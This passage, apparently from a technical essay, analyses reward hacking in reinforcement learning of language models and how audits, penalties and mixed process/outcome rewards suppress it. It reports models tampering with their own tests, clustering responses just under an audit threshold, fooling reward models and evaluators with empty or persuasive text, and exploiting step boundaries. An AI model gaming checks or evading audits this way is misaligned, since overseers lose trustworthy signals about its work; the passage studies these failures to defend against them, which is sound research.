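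How developers use the second model seems to matter a great deal. Using the lower of the two models' scores as the reward, without audits, gave a win rate of only 0.614, well below the rate from training on the first model alone. The second model was more useful for deciding when to obtain the trusted score than as part of the reward.

The model can also learn to stay just under a fixed threshold. Economists look for tax avoidance by counting how many people report incomes just below a point where the rules get stricter. By the same method, there were about 4% more responses than expected just under the audit threshold, and practically no excess when audits were random. The interval for the difference includes zero, so this is only a weak sign of avoidance. The audit rate was rising at the time, so the model wasn't escaping audits on any large scale.

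Random selection removes the threshold, but the check itself can still have weaknesses. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a monitor which intervenes often or penalises heavily can come to dominate the reward, and that models then learn to fool it. When they simulated monitors that erred at random, the models had no pattern to exploit, and the results followed the expected reward for cheating, much as Becker's arithmetic predicts. In the writing experiment, the trusted score also came from learned models, so frequent audits could in principle have taught the model being trained to exploit those models. The two runs with full auditing would have been the most exposed to this risk, but they had the highest win rate.

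## Which attempts to audit: two coding experiments

In the writing experiment, aiming audits at suspicious responses helped slightly, if at all. Li and colleagues found a far larger effect in coding, where they could audit about a third of the attempts that passed a partial check. Choosing these at random left undetected failures almost as common as with no audits. When they instead started with the prompts on which the fewest attempts had passed, undetected failures nearly disappeared, with the same penalty and about half as many audits.

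### Two tasks with a test the model can tamper with

One experiment trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in an environment that Wong and colleagues built. The partial check runs tests on the model's code, but the response can interfere with the testing. The whole-task grade comes from the problem's real test suite. A response earns 3.5 if it passes the partial check and 0.5 if it only compiles.

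The other experiment used an arithmetic puzzle from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which was designed for studying this kind of cheating. The model must combine some given numbers to reach a target. It writes both a solution file and a test file, so it can alter the puzzle or the test instead of solving the original puzzle. The whole-task grade checks the model's expression against the original puzzle. Passing the partial check earns a reward of 1.2, and a well-formed response that doesn't pass earns 0.2.

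Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on this task by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to cheat, including Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which Li and colleagues then used. Several others learned to cheat after first imitating a stronger model's solutions, about 1.2% of which cheated. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the tests, but the tests were a partial check, so solutions that used the shortcut stayed in the training data.

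Li and colleagues started every run from a model that already produced undetected failures in about a quarter of its attempts. They trained it for 40 more steps of GRPO, with 256 attempts per step.

In both tasks, one model writes a single response, with no separate components. The partial check gives wrong results because the model tampers with it, whereas the tests in the sales report do so because none of them covers the boundary between the cleaner and the calculator. The arithmetic of groups still applies, since it depends only on how many attempts pass the partial check and how many of those are failures.

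### Why a failure gains most when few siblings pass

For example, in a group of eight attempts at one prompt, an attempt earns 1 if it passes the partial check and 0 otherwise. Every passing attempt, sound or not, gets the following advantage.

| Attempts that pass | Advantage without division | Advantage divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.88 | +2.47 |
| 2 | +0.75 | +1.62 |
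| 4 | +0.50 | +0.94 |
| 6 | +0.25 | +0.54 |
| 7 | +0.13 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Training strongly reinforces a lone pass because its score is far above the group's average. If seven of eight attempts pass, each passing score is close to the average, so training reinforces those attempts only slightly. For k passes among K attempts, the last column is √((K − 1)(K − k)/(Kk)).

Dividing by the standard deviation increases the differences in advantage at the low end of the table. A lone pass gets 1.75 times the advantage that each pass gets when there are four, and the division raises that ratio to 2.6. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified the division as a source of bias because it weights questions differently depending on their difficulty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated that the division raised the share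 of the training signal that came from extremely easy or extremely hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7% in a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

Groups with few passes also tend to contain more cheating, presumably because they come from problems the model can't solve honestly. During the first five steps in LeetCode, 55% to 63% of audits in low-pass groups caught a failure, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups.

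### Cancelling the push and reversing it

Suppose four of the eight attempts pass but are actually failures. The trainer audits all four and gives each the ordinary failing reward of 0. All eight attempts now have the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Failures that pass in unaudited groups still get positive advantages.

To push the model away from the failures, a caught failure has to earn less than an attempt that never passed. Let a be the reward for passing, b the reward for not passing and c the reward for a caught failure. If k of K attempts pass and all of them are failures, each one's advantage before the audit, without division, is

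(a − b)(K − k)/K

After the audit it is

(c − b)(K − k)/K

The second is the exact opposite of the first when c − b = −(a − b), which gives

c = 2b − a

Li and colleagues call this the reflected penalty, because it places c as far below b as a is above b. The penalty is −2.5 in LeetCode and −0.8 in Countdown-Code. In the group of eight, the four failures go from +0.94 to −0.94, and the four attempts that never passed go from −0.94 to +0.94.

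When the trainer divides by the standard deviation, any c below b almost completely reverses the push in such a group, because the division removes the difference in scale. A single LeetCode run with c = −0.25 also suppressed the failures.

The ordinary failing reward has more effect in a mixed group. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, but only one of them is sound. Without an audit, both get an advantage of +1.62. If an audit catches the unsound one, a reward of 0 lowers its advantage to −0.35, the same as for the six attempts that never passed. The reflected penalty lowers it to −1.87.

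The choice of c made a large difference in training. Li and colleagues audited the eight lowest-pass groups at every LeetCode step and gave caught failures the ordinary failing reward. In the last ten steps, 46.4% of attempts were undetected failures, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, the rate was 0.04% with about half as many audits.

Even auditing every passing attempt wasn't reliable with the ordinary failing reward. Three runs with the ordinary reward ended with failure rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%, while three runs with the reflected penalty ended at zero. This is probably because tampering had no downside under the ordinary reward. A response that tampered and failed the real tests earned as much as an honest failure, and one that tampered but also solved the problem kept its full reward.

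### The main comparison

In low-pass-first auditing, the trainer sorts the groups by how many attempts passed and audits whole groups, starting with the fewest passes, until the budget runs out. If the next group is too large for the remaining budget, the trainer audits it with a probability that makes the expected total match the budget. In the random-order comparison, the trainer shuffles the groups instead of sorting them and then follows the same procedure.

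All the LeetCode results below use the reflected penalty. The budget is a share of the attempts that pass the partial check, while the failure rate is calculated over all attempts in the last ten steps.

| Which attempts the trainer audits | Budget | Undetected failures | Audits per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.4% | 0 | 1 |
| Single attempts at random | 33% | 45.6–55.8% | about 2,650 | 3 |
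| Whole groups in random order | 33% | 36.3–51.7% | 2,451–2,714 | 3 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 33% | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 | 3 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 20% | 0.1–0.3% | about 850 | 2 |
| Whole groups, fewest passes first | 10% | 40.2–45.0% | 801 in one run | 2 |

Low-pass-first auditing removed nearly all the failures within about ten steps. It also needed fewer audits, because the budget depends on the number of passing attempts, which drops when failures stop passing. On new problems, the three models trained this way cheated successfully in at most 0.3% of responses, while those trained with random-order audits did so in 49% to 62%. Both sets of models solved about the same share of the problems.

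A single random-order run in Countdown-Code, with a 28% budget, also failed. It used 69% more audits than low-pass-first auditing but ended with 50.1% undetected failures, compared with 0.08%. Here the cheating did lower accuracy, as the model trained with low-pass-first auditing solved 5.3 percentage points more of the new puzzles.

The failure rate understates how much the behaviour differed. In the last ten steps of the random-order LeetCode runs, the models tampered with the testing in 84% to 95% of all responses, including nearly all the correct ones. With low-pass-first auditing, they did so in less than 0.4%. On the easiest third of another set of new problems, the random-order models tampered in 98.6% of responses, but only 1.9% were undetected failures because the code usually worked anyway. A developer who audited only easy tasks would have concluded that these models almost never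 cheated.

### How small the budget can be

In the LeetCode experiment, a 10% audit budget was too small and saved almost no audits. The run in the table used 801, almost as many as runs with twice the budget, because its failed attempts kept passing the partial check, which left more attempts to audit at each step.

The audited groups were too few to outweigh the reinforcement that failures got elsewhere. The previous section described a run that made up for this by multiplying the correction by 3.1. Li and colleagues chose that factor because a full audit would have changed the total advantage of the failures 3.1 times as much as the 10% audit did. The run used 456 audits, a third as many as the run with the same random seed and a 33% budget. The group-level correction that Sakib and colleagues proposed also worked at 10%, ending at 0.8% with 540 audits. Each of these results comes from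 a single run.

The 20% budget wasn't always enough either. In a separate pilot, Li and colleagues began auditing after 40 more steps of unaudited training, and low-pass-first auditing with a 20% budget left undetected failures at 31%. This was also a single run, but it suggests that waiting makes the habit harder to remove.

Targeting by pass count can also stop working if cheating spreads. In the LeetCode runs that used the ordinary failing reward, the share of failures in groups where at least 12 of 16 attempts passed rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the groups with the fewest passes contained no more failures than randomly chosen groups.

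### Why random selection left the failures in place

Three groups of eight are enough to reproduce the main result. Suppose one attempt passes in the first group, two in the second and six in the third, and all nine are failures. Adding up their advantages, with division, gives a total push towards failure of

2.47 + 3.24 + 3.24 = +8.95

A one-third budget allows three audits. Low-pass-first auditing uses them on the first two groups and reverses the sign of both, so the total becomes −2.47 − 3.24 + 3.24, or −2.47. If the trainer instead gives each group a one-in-three chance of an audit, the expected number of audits is the same, but the average total is +2.98, so training would still reinforce the failures.

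In a group whose passing attempts are all failures, a random audit with probability p reverses the advantage A with that probability and leaves it alone otherwise. The average is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

This stays positive until the trainer audits more than half the groups. If the trainer divides by the standard deviation, a larger penalty doesn't change that threshold, because the division caps the reversal.

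Without the division, the average turns negative when p(a − c) > a − b. This is the deterrence condition from the inspection game, with a − c as the penalty F and a − b as the gain g. In LeetCode, g is 3 and the reflected penalty takes away 6, so auditing a third of attempts takes away 2 on average. Tampering still earns more reward on average on any problem the agent would otherwise honestly fail. Li and colleagues don't describe their result in terms of deterrence, but the connection follows from their formulas.

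One of their side experiments supports this account. They audited 40% of passing attempts at random and cut the reward for a caught failure to −11.5, which makes the average loss 6, twice the gain. Auditing whole groups still failed in both runs, as expected if the division caps the penalty and p is below a half. Auditing single attempts lowered the failure rate in the last ten steps by 32 to 39 points, although the rate in one of the two runs had climbed back to 13.7%. Single audits probably did better because catching one failure also shrinks the advantage of the uncaught failures in its group.

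Developers can estimate the total push before they train. Li and colleagues did so on about 1,000 prompts for each of 39 runs. The sign of the estimate correctly predicted whether the audits would suppress the failures in 33 runs. They had registered 16 of the predictions in advance, and 13 of those were right. The size of the push did not reliably predict how well the audits would work. In the late-starting pilot, a rule that could audit only part of a group made the push more negative than low-pass-first auditing did, but left 48% undetected failures instead of 31%.

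### What unbiased weighting cost

Inverse-probability weighting compensates for the shortage of audits by making each correction larger. In Countdown-Code, with 28% of passing attempts audited, a caught failure must receive a reward of 1.2 − 2/0.28, or −5.94, for failures to average the reflected reward of −0.8. That average is well below the 0.2 for an attempt that doesn't pass, so cheating lowers the expected reward. Li and colleagues used this weighting without dividing by the standard deviation, and undetected failures fell below 1% in all three runs.

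But the resulting models solved 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points fewer new puzzles than those trained with low-pass-first auditing. In the run with the largest gap, they solved about 41%, compared with about 52%.

The models trained with weighting also left more answers unfinished at the length limit (3% to 14%). The limit itself had little effect on accuracy, because letting 1,779 cut-off answers continue to twice the length made only nine of them correct. Among finished answers, the low-pass-first models were still 4.5 to 5.9 points ahead.

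Noise is the best explanation so far. Suppose four of eight attempts are failures that pass unless the trainer catches them, and the other four are honest attempts that don't pass. Under a full audit with the reflected penalty, each failure has an advantage of −0.5 and each honest attempt has +0.5. With weighting, if the trainer catches one failure, that failure gets −5.75 and the three uncaught ones get +1.39. If the trainer catches none, which happens 27% of the time, all four failures get +0.5 and the honest attempts get −0.5. The averages are right, but an honest attempt's advantage can change sign depending on which other attempts the trainer audits.

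As the previous section described, the group-level correction lost about as much accuracy, while a full audit came close to low-pass-first auditing but needed about 5,000 audits instead of 1,400. Low-pass-first auditing is deliberately biased, since it may never examine high-pass groups. In these runs, a steady but biased correction did less harm than an unbiased one that varied erratically. With three runs of each method, the evidence for the accuracy gap is fairly good.

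### How division defeats weighting of single attempts

As the section on audit sampling showed, dividing by the standard deviation caps the effect of a weighted audit. In a group of K attempts, the cap is (K − 1)/√K in either direction, or 2.47 for eight attempts. As a caught failure's reward falls, the advantage of every other attempt, including uncaught failures, approaches +1/√K, or +0.35 for eight attempts.

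*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) proves a similar result for any abnormal reward, such as one from a faulty check. The normalisation hides the abnormality's size and spreads its effect over the whole group.

For the group with four failures, Li and colleagues calculated the total advantage of the failures, divided by eight. It is +0.468 without an audit and −0.468 under a full audit. Weighted audits of single attempts at a 28% rate should also average −0.468, but with the division they average +0.016, so the model gets almost no push away from cheating. In a Countdown-Code run that combined weighting with division, undetected failures ended at 19.1%, versus 0.8% in the matching run without division.

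Developers can drop the division or apply the weight after it, as the group-level correction does. Low-pass-first auditing works either way. Without the division, the models scored 4 to 11 points higher on the training puzzles in all three Countdown-Code runs but wrote 18% to 30% more text.

### Why random audits worked in the digit task

In the digit-replacement task, Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of accepted answers and ended with over 95% correct. No experiment has tested the differences between their set-up and the coding tasks one at a time, so any explanation of why the results differ is partly inference.

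The best-supported explanation for why random audits didn't work in the coding runs is that their correction was too weak. They carried a fixed penalty that was too small for the audit rate. In the digit task, each corrective move was at least as long as the ordinary training step, even when the audits had found few failures. Random selection was not the problem, because the failures nearly vanished when Li and colleagues kept it in Countdown-Code but used weighting to enlarge the correction.

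Normalisation also contributed. Moya and colleagues divided the ordinary reward by the group's standard deviation but computed the audit correction separately, so the division couldn't cap the correction. The contrast between 19.1% and 0.8% in Countdown-Code shows that such a cap can make a large difference.

The tasks themselves probably differ in how much reward the model loses when it stops cheating. The digit model answered 30.5% of prompts correctly before reinforcement learning, and a correct answer earned the same reward as a copied hint, so the gain g from the shortcut was close to zero on prompts the model could answer. In LeetCode, failures were concentrated on problems the model often couldn't solve. The random-order models produced undetected failures on 32% of attempts at the hardest third of new problems, compared with 1.9% on the easiest third. On a problem it can't solve,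 a model that stops tampering loses 3 points of reward.

Li and colleagues also tried the digit task's projected correction in Countdown-Code, with random audits at 28%. The original version ruined the model within one step, so they adapted it to their training method. Undetected failures rose to 64.8% with the adapted version, but ended at 15.2% without the projection.

The projection probably did harm because it is meant to keep the pass rate unchanged. In the digit task, that turned failures into correct answers. But when the model can't solve a puzzle, it can only replace a cheating answer with one that fails, and the projection hinders that change because it lowers the pass rate. This is a guess, because the adaptation also changed the size of the correction and how the projection works.

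### What would change with long agent tasks

Both coding environments have a whole-task grade that a program can compute quickly, so the researchers limited the grading budget by choice. Khalifa and colleagues designed their puzzle with a true check that is exact and quick to run, to measure cheating precisely. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested an expensive or unreliable grade, and that a grade with blind spots could push the model towards exploiting them. Their models had 3 and 4 billion parameters, and the runs covered 40 steps after cheating had appeared. They don't know whether cheating would return in longer training.

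For agents trained on subtasks, the main uncertainty is whether the pass count would help in choosing which attempts to audit. In the coding tasks, a low count marks a problem on which the model is more likely to cheat. A cleaner that passes its own test 95% of the time would have all eight attempts pass in about two thirds of its groups. The few low counts would mostly reflect ordinary errors unrelated to the choice of unit, and auditing the groups with the fewest passes first would leave the groups with eight passes until last.

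If every passing attempt has the same 20% chance of being a failure, the formulas of Li and colleagues give little reason to sort the groups. Without division, an audit in a group with eight passes is worth about 90% as much as one in a group with five. Random audits would then do nearly as well, and they would need only a small penalty for the unit mismatch, which earns the cleaner no extra reward. Low-pass-first auditing is better suited to subtasks that an agent often can't complete honestly, such as collecting invoices when a shop's system is down, where the collector invents them.

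## Mixing process and outcome rewards on reasoning problems

The other remedy regularly includes the whole-task grade in the reward, along with the rewards for the parts, instead of using it for random audits. Most experiments with such mixtures use mathematics problems, where one model writes a solution in a single response. The parts are the steps of the solution, and the whole-task grade depends on whether the final answer matches the known one. The process reward often comes from a process reward model, a language model trained to score individual steps.

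These reasoning problems involve no separately trained components, and their step checks use more context than the tests in the sales report. A process reward model scores each step using the question and all earlier steps, so it can detect when a line of algebra misuses the line above, whereas the calculator's test in the sales report doesn't use the cleaner's table.

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on grade-school problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Outcome feedback alone produced about as many right answers as process feedback and needed less labelling, but correct reasoning steps required process feedback or a model that imitated it. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation* (2025), Cheng, Qiao and colleagues attribute much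 of the trouble with these models to summing the step scores.

### Sampling the outcome or blending it in

A trainer can give the outcome reward on a fraction of the problems or include it in every score. The two methods can give the same average advantage, as in the example of the eight sales runs. With an equal blend (w = 0.5), the run with the unit mismatch has an advantage of −0.28. Suppose the trainer instead tosses one coin to decide whether to score all eight runs by the whole-task grade alone or by the subtask rewards alone. The mismatched run then gets −0.63 half the time and +0.06 the other half, which also averages −0.28.

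The coin toss halves the number of whole-task grades, but the advantage now varies with a standard deviation of 0.34. In general, if the trainer uses the outcome reward O with probability w and the process reward S otherwise, a run's expected reward is wO + (1 − w)S, exactly as in the blend. The sampling adds a variance of

w(1 − w)(O − S)²

For the training run priced earlier, a weight of 0.1 costs $1.28 million in whole-task grades with blending and $128,000 with sampling. The mismatched run's advantage averages −0.006 with either method, but with sampling its standard deviation is 0.21, so it would take many groups to distinguish such a small effect from noise. Developers face the same tradeoff between money and variance when they choose an audit rate.

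The blend and the coin toss agree only with one toss per group, so that all runs in a group are scored the same way. Even then, they differ if the trainer divides by the group's standard deviation. The mismatched run then gets −0.92 under the blend but averages −0.33 under the coin toss, because the division magnifies small differences between subtask scores in groups that get no whole-task grade.

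### What summed step scores teach

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a collection of human judgements about individual solution steps. Reinforcement learning usually credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the effect with a nine-step response that reaches a wrong answer. Its first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The last column of the table uses their alternative way of assigning credit.

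| Step | Step score | Credit when summed | Credit when weighted towards the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
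| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing reinforces all the planning, even though the answer is wrong, and discourages all the solving, including the two solving steps that scored well. A model can raise its reward by planning and never solving. Cheng and colleagues show a response in which the model works through seven steps about trigonometric identities, each under its own heading, without putting in any numbers.

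Summing step scores also favors longer responses. A correct solution with four steps that score 0.9 each gets a total of 3.6, while a response with six such steps and a serious error scored at −0.5 gets 4.9.

The alternative values a response by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score, because each of them led there, and the later steps receive nothing. Cheng and colleagues approximate this by adjusting each score rᵢ before adding up:

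rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

The exponential gives low scores more weight, and a smaller T makes the effect stronger. The table uses T = 1 for readability. With T = 0.1, as in the training runs, the nine adjusted scores would add up to −0.66, close to the worst single score of −0.70. Under a strict minimum, padding a response with extra steps can lower its value but never raise it.

Scoring the sales report by its lowest subtask reward would not reveal the unit mismatch, because all four components pass their tests and the lowest reward is still 1. It would only change the score when a component fails its own tests, in which case one failure would reduce the reward to 0 instead of 0.75.

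### Known answers for one problem in ten

PURE, a method from Cheng and colleagues, can combine process and outcome rewards. They trained on about 8,000 competition problems, using step scores on all of them, and kept the known answers for a random tenth, about 800. A right answer on one of those added 1 to the reward. For comparison, they trained one version on step scores alone and another on outcomes alone, with all 8,000 answers. The figures are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks, and every version that used step scores used worst-step credit.

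| Model | Before training | Process only | Outcome only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The mixed reward had the highest average score on all three models, but its lead of four to five points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 questions. On AMC23, the model trained with the mixed reward scored 82.5% and the models trained with the other two rewards scored 60%, a difference of nine questions. Without AMC23, the three averages are 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0. The results on the other two models are better evidence for mixing, because the mixed reward still leads by about 2.5 points without AMC23.

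Even that evidence has weaknesses. The process-only versions trained at half the learning rate of the others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the five process-only scores are identical to the scores an appendix gives for a 230-step mixed run, so one set may be mislabelled. Every score comes from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) of its run, which favours unstable methods because a run whose performance later collapses is still scored at its peak.

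The methods differ more clearly in how training progressed than in their averages. With summed scores, training collapsed around step 25, even when the known answers were in the mixture. By step 80 the average had fallen to about 30, well below that of the untrained model. With worst-step credit and no known answers, training went well until step 270, when the share of right answers dropped sharply while the process reward kept rising. Cheng and colleagues saw this exploitation of the process reward in every process-only experiment. The mixed run with worst-step credit stayed stable. On one benchmark, both runs with worst-step credit reached the accuracy of outcome-only training in about 30% as many steps.

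The deterrence condition may explain why the same 800 answers failed with summed scores and succeeded with worst-step credit. A right answer earns 1 point on a tenth of the problems, so it is worth 0.1 on average. When the trainer sums step scores, planning steps can earn two or three points in a single response. With worst-step credit, a trick gains only the amount by which its worst step outscores the worst step of an honest solution, which is probably small for a problem the model can solve. Cheng and colleagues make the related point that summing lets the value of a response grow with its number of steps.

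Late in the process-only runs, the model exploited the process reward model by answering "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or by writing nothing at all. These responses received high scores because the process reward model scores each step from what comes before it, so the score can't reflect that nothing follows. Of the agent failures described earlier, this most resembles the project in which nobody was assigned the core module.

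The same 800 problems were used throughout, so the other 7,200 never received an outcome reward. Moya and colleagues found that a fixed audited set like this can leave failures outside it uncorrected. The fixed set was probably enough here because giving an empty answer works the same way on every problem, so training against it on 800 problems also suppresses it on the rest, but a fault confined to a few ungraded problems could survive.

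The model being trained also exploited the boundaries between steps. The process reward model treats each block of text between blank lines as one step. In one version of the training, the baseline penalised responses with many steps, and the model being trained stopped writing blank lines, so a whole solution counted as one step. An agent that decides where its subtasks begin and end could do something similar.

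Cheng and colleagues also doubled the process reward in a mixed run on Qwen2.5-7B. Averaged over all problems, this lowers the share of the outcome reward from about 0.09 to 0.05, if both rewards have a similar range. Training collapsed at step 365, but the problem started with the outcome reward. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses reached the right answer and earned full credit, and within five updates the model was repeating itself everywhere. Giving such responses 0 instead of 1 didn't help much, because the model switched to repetition with near-synonyms, which the repetition detector missed. The analysis covers only the doubled run, so it's hard to say how much the doubling contributed to the collapse.

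A tenth of the known answers was enough only because a large set of human step judgements already existed to train the process reward model. Developers of a sales-report system would have to pay for equivalent judgements.

### Showing an evaluator the true answer

An even smaller fraction of known answers helped in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026). A language model read each solution and was asked whether the answer was correct, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on grade-school word problems and served as its own evaluator.

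Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as fast as with true answers. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The model began to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and to repeat its answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different evaluators made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

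The researchers then included the true answer in the evaluator's prompt for a fraction of the problems. Accuracy remained stable over the same long training when they did this for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly at 1%.

Their explanation is that the known answers anchor the evaluator's idea of correctness. The logarithmic reward may also deter wrong but persuasive answers, because the penalty for being exposed is large enough to matter even when exposure is rare. Suppose the evaluator gives a right answer a 95% chance of being correct and a wrong but persuasive one 99%. The rewards are −0.05 and −0.01, so the wrong answer earns 0.04 more. If the evaluator can see the true answer and gives the wrong one a 0.1% chance, the reward is −6.9. At an exposure rate of 1%, this lowers the average reward by about 0.07, more than the 0.04 gain. The trainer subtracted the group's average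 without dividing by the standard deviation, so the large penalty was not scaled down.

This evaluator scores the whole answer, rather than the separate steps, at low cost. For the sales report, the counterpart would be a model that reads every finished report and is also given the true regional totals for one report in a hundred. At five dollars each, the 2,560 sets of totals for the earlier training run would cost $12,800. The mathematics problems suited the method better than sales reports would, because the true answer to each problem is a single number that is always right and can be compared without judgement.

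### Fixed weights and a gate

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, combined process and outcome rewards in every score. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on artificial word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. A program generates each problem from a graph in which every quantity depends on earlier ones, so the researchers know the correct intermediate values as well as the answer.

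The process reward is the share of the required quantities that a solution gets right. To count, a quantity must appear in the solution, have the right value and depend on the right earlier quantities. The models first learned from problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained by GRPO on problems with 11 to 14, under one of four rewards:

- the outcome alone
- 0.2 for the outcome and 0.8 for the process
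- 0.5 for each
- a gate, which pays the outcome reward only if every required step is right and pays nothing otherwise

The results below give the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts. The problems with 15 to 20 operations were longer than any in training.

| Reward | 2–14 operations, 1 attempt | 15–20 operations, 1 attempt | 2–14 operations, 128 attempts | 15–20 operations, 128 attempts |
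|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 70.7 | 5.6 | 94.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.2 outcome, 0.8 process | 75.4 | 9.9 | 94.7 | 27.7 |
| 0.5 outcome, 0.5 process | 75.3 | 9.0 | 94.6 | 26.2 |
| Gate | 75.9 | 9.7 | 95.0 | 25.8 |

All three rewards with a process component beat the outcome reward alone by three to five points in a single attempt. The differences among the three are too small to rank them, and without a process-only run, it isn't clear that the outcome component contributed anything.

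The scoring rule also favoured the mixed rewards. A solution counted as correct only if the answer and every required step were right, which is the same criterion the gated reward uses. The outcome-only model therefore lost points for missing or wrong steps, which its reward did not measure. The experiment shows that rewarding sound steps produces more solutions with sound steps, but it does not show whether it produces more right answers.

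*Reproduction logbook*, a separate check of the published claims, rejects the claim about process rewards. It reports that shortcuts became rarer on the hardest problems, but success within 128 attempts fell almost to zero. The check involved no retraining, and its figures don't match those in the table, so I would not put much weight on it.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to prevent the reverse of the failure in the sales report. Their outcome-only model could reach a right answer through wrong steps, whereas the sales components each do acceptable work but together produce a wrong report. In the word problems, a solution with every required step right must also have the right answer, because the answer is the last of the required quantities. The check also covers the connections between steps. For an equally complete check, a sales developer would need to know every correct table and total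 in advance, and no failures would then go undetected.

Few tasks come with such complete solutions. Kim and colleagues (2026) try to extend exact step checks to other tasks. They first teach the model to state its intermediate claims in a fixed format, so that a program can extract and verify them, and then reward both the claims and the final prediction.

Mixing rewards can also improve one result while worsening another. In a further experiment, Rentschler and Roberts added two rewards on every example, one for matching the reference answer and one based on the evaluator's judgment of whether the supplied text supported the answer. They put both on the same scale so that neither would dominate. Compared with training on the reference answers alone, this raised accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness to a supplied text from 61.8% to 70.4%, but lowered exact matches on the reading tasks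 from 62.1% to 57.0%. One of the eight reading datasets accounted for about two thirds of that drop.

Some mixed rewards use the process component only for penalties. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) rewards correct answers to multiple-choice medical questions and deducts a weighted penalty for each of two tricks. The first is stating the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, which a program detects by comparing the text with stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second is writing at length before the reasoning section begins. Good steps add nothing to the reward, so a model can't raise its score by adding more of them, but the penalties cover only tricks that the developers already know. Moonshot's reward for the orchestrator in Kimi K2.5 also combines process and outcome terms, in a setting much closer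 to agent work split into subtasks.

### How much weight the whole needs

The weights 0.2 and 0.8 would be a poor choice for the sales report. If the cleaner's test accepts only thousands, a run that reports in thousands passes all four tests but produces a wrong report, while a run that reports in dollars fails one test but produces a correct report. With four equally weighted parts, the two runs score as follows.

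| Weight on the whole | Wrong report, four parts pass | Correct report, three parts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

At a weight of 0.2, the two runs earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the correct report. Below 0.2, it favors the wrong one. A weight of 0.09 was enough in the first sales example because the test there accepted either unit, so the cleaner lost no reward by reporting correctly.

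With n equally weighted parts, a correct whole with m failed parts beats a wrong whole with none when

w > m / (m + n)

For one failed part out of four, the threshold is 1/5. For one out of twenty, it is about 0.05, because each part matters less. If the developers train the cleaner alone and blend the whole-task grade only with the cleaner's own test, n is 1 and the threshold is 1/2. With a weight above 1/2, every correct report scores higher than every wrong one, however many parts fail.

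A weight of 0.2 on the final answer was less risky in Zhang and colleagues' word problems. With a dozen required quantities sharing the other 0.8, each is worth about 0.07, so the right answer counts for as much as three of them. Their step check also never penalises correct work for a quantity it gets right, so the conflict over units does not arise.

When only some problems receive an outcome grade, each correct outcome needs a larger reward to have the same average effect. Suppose the developers average the four subtask rewards on every run and, as in PURE, add 1 for a correct whole on a tenth of the problems. Writing dollars then loses 0.25 on every run and gains 0.1 on average, so training favours writing thousands and getting the report wrong. To reverse this, the bonus for each correct whole in the graded tenth would have to exceed 2.5. Scoring by the worst part prevents padding, but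 failing a single faulty test then cancels the reward for every other part. The process reward falls from 1 to 0, and the bonus would have to exceed 10.

A gate depends even more on the quality of the tests. If the cleaner's test accepts both units, the gate gives a reward of 1 when the report is correct and every part passes, and 0 otherwise. It also saves a little money, because only the 81% of runs that pass all their tests need a whole-task grade. If the test accepts only thousands, runs in dollars fail the test and runs in thousands produce the wrong report, so every run scores 0 and the model learns nothing. In that case, a blend with a weight above 0.2 would still push the cleaner towards dollars.

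## Kimi K2.5: whole-task reward for an orchestrator with frozen subagents

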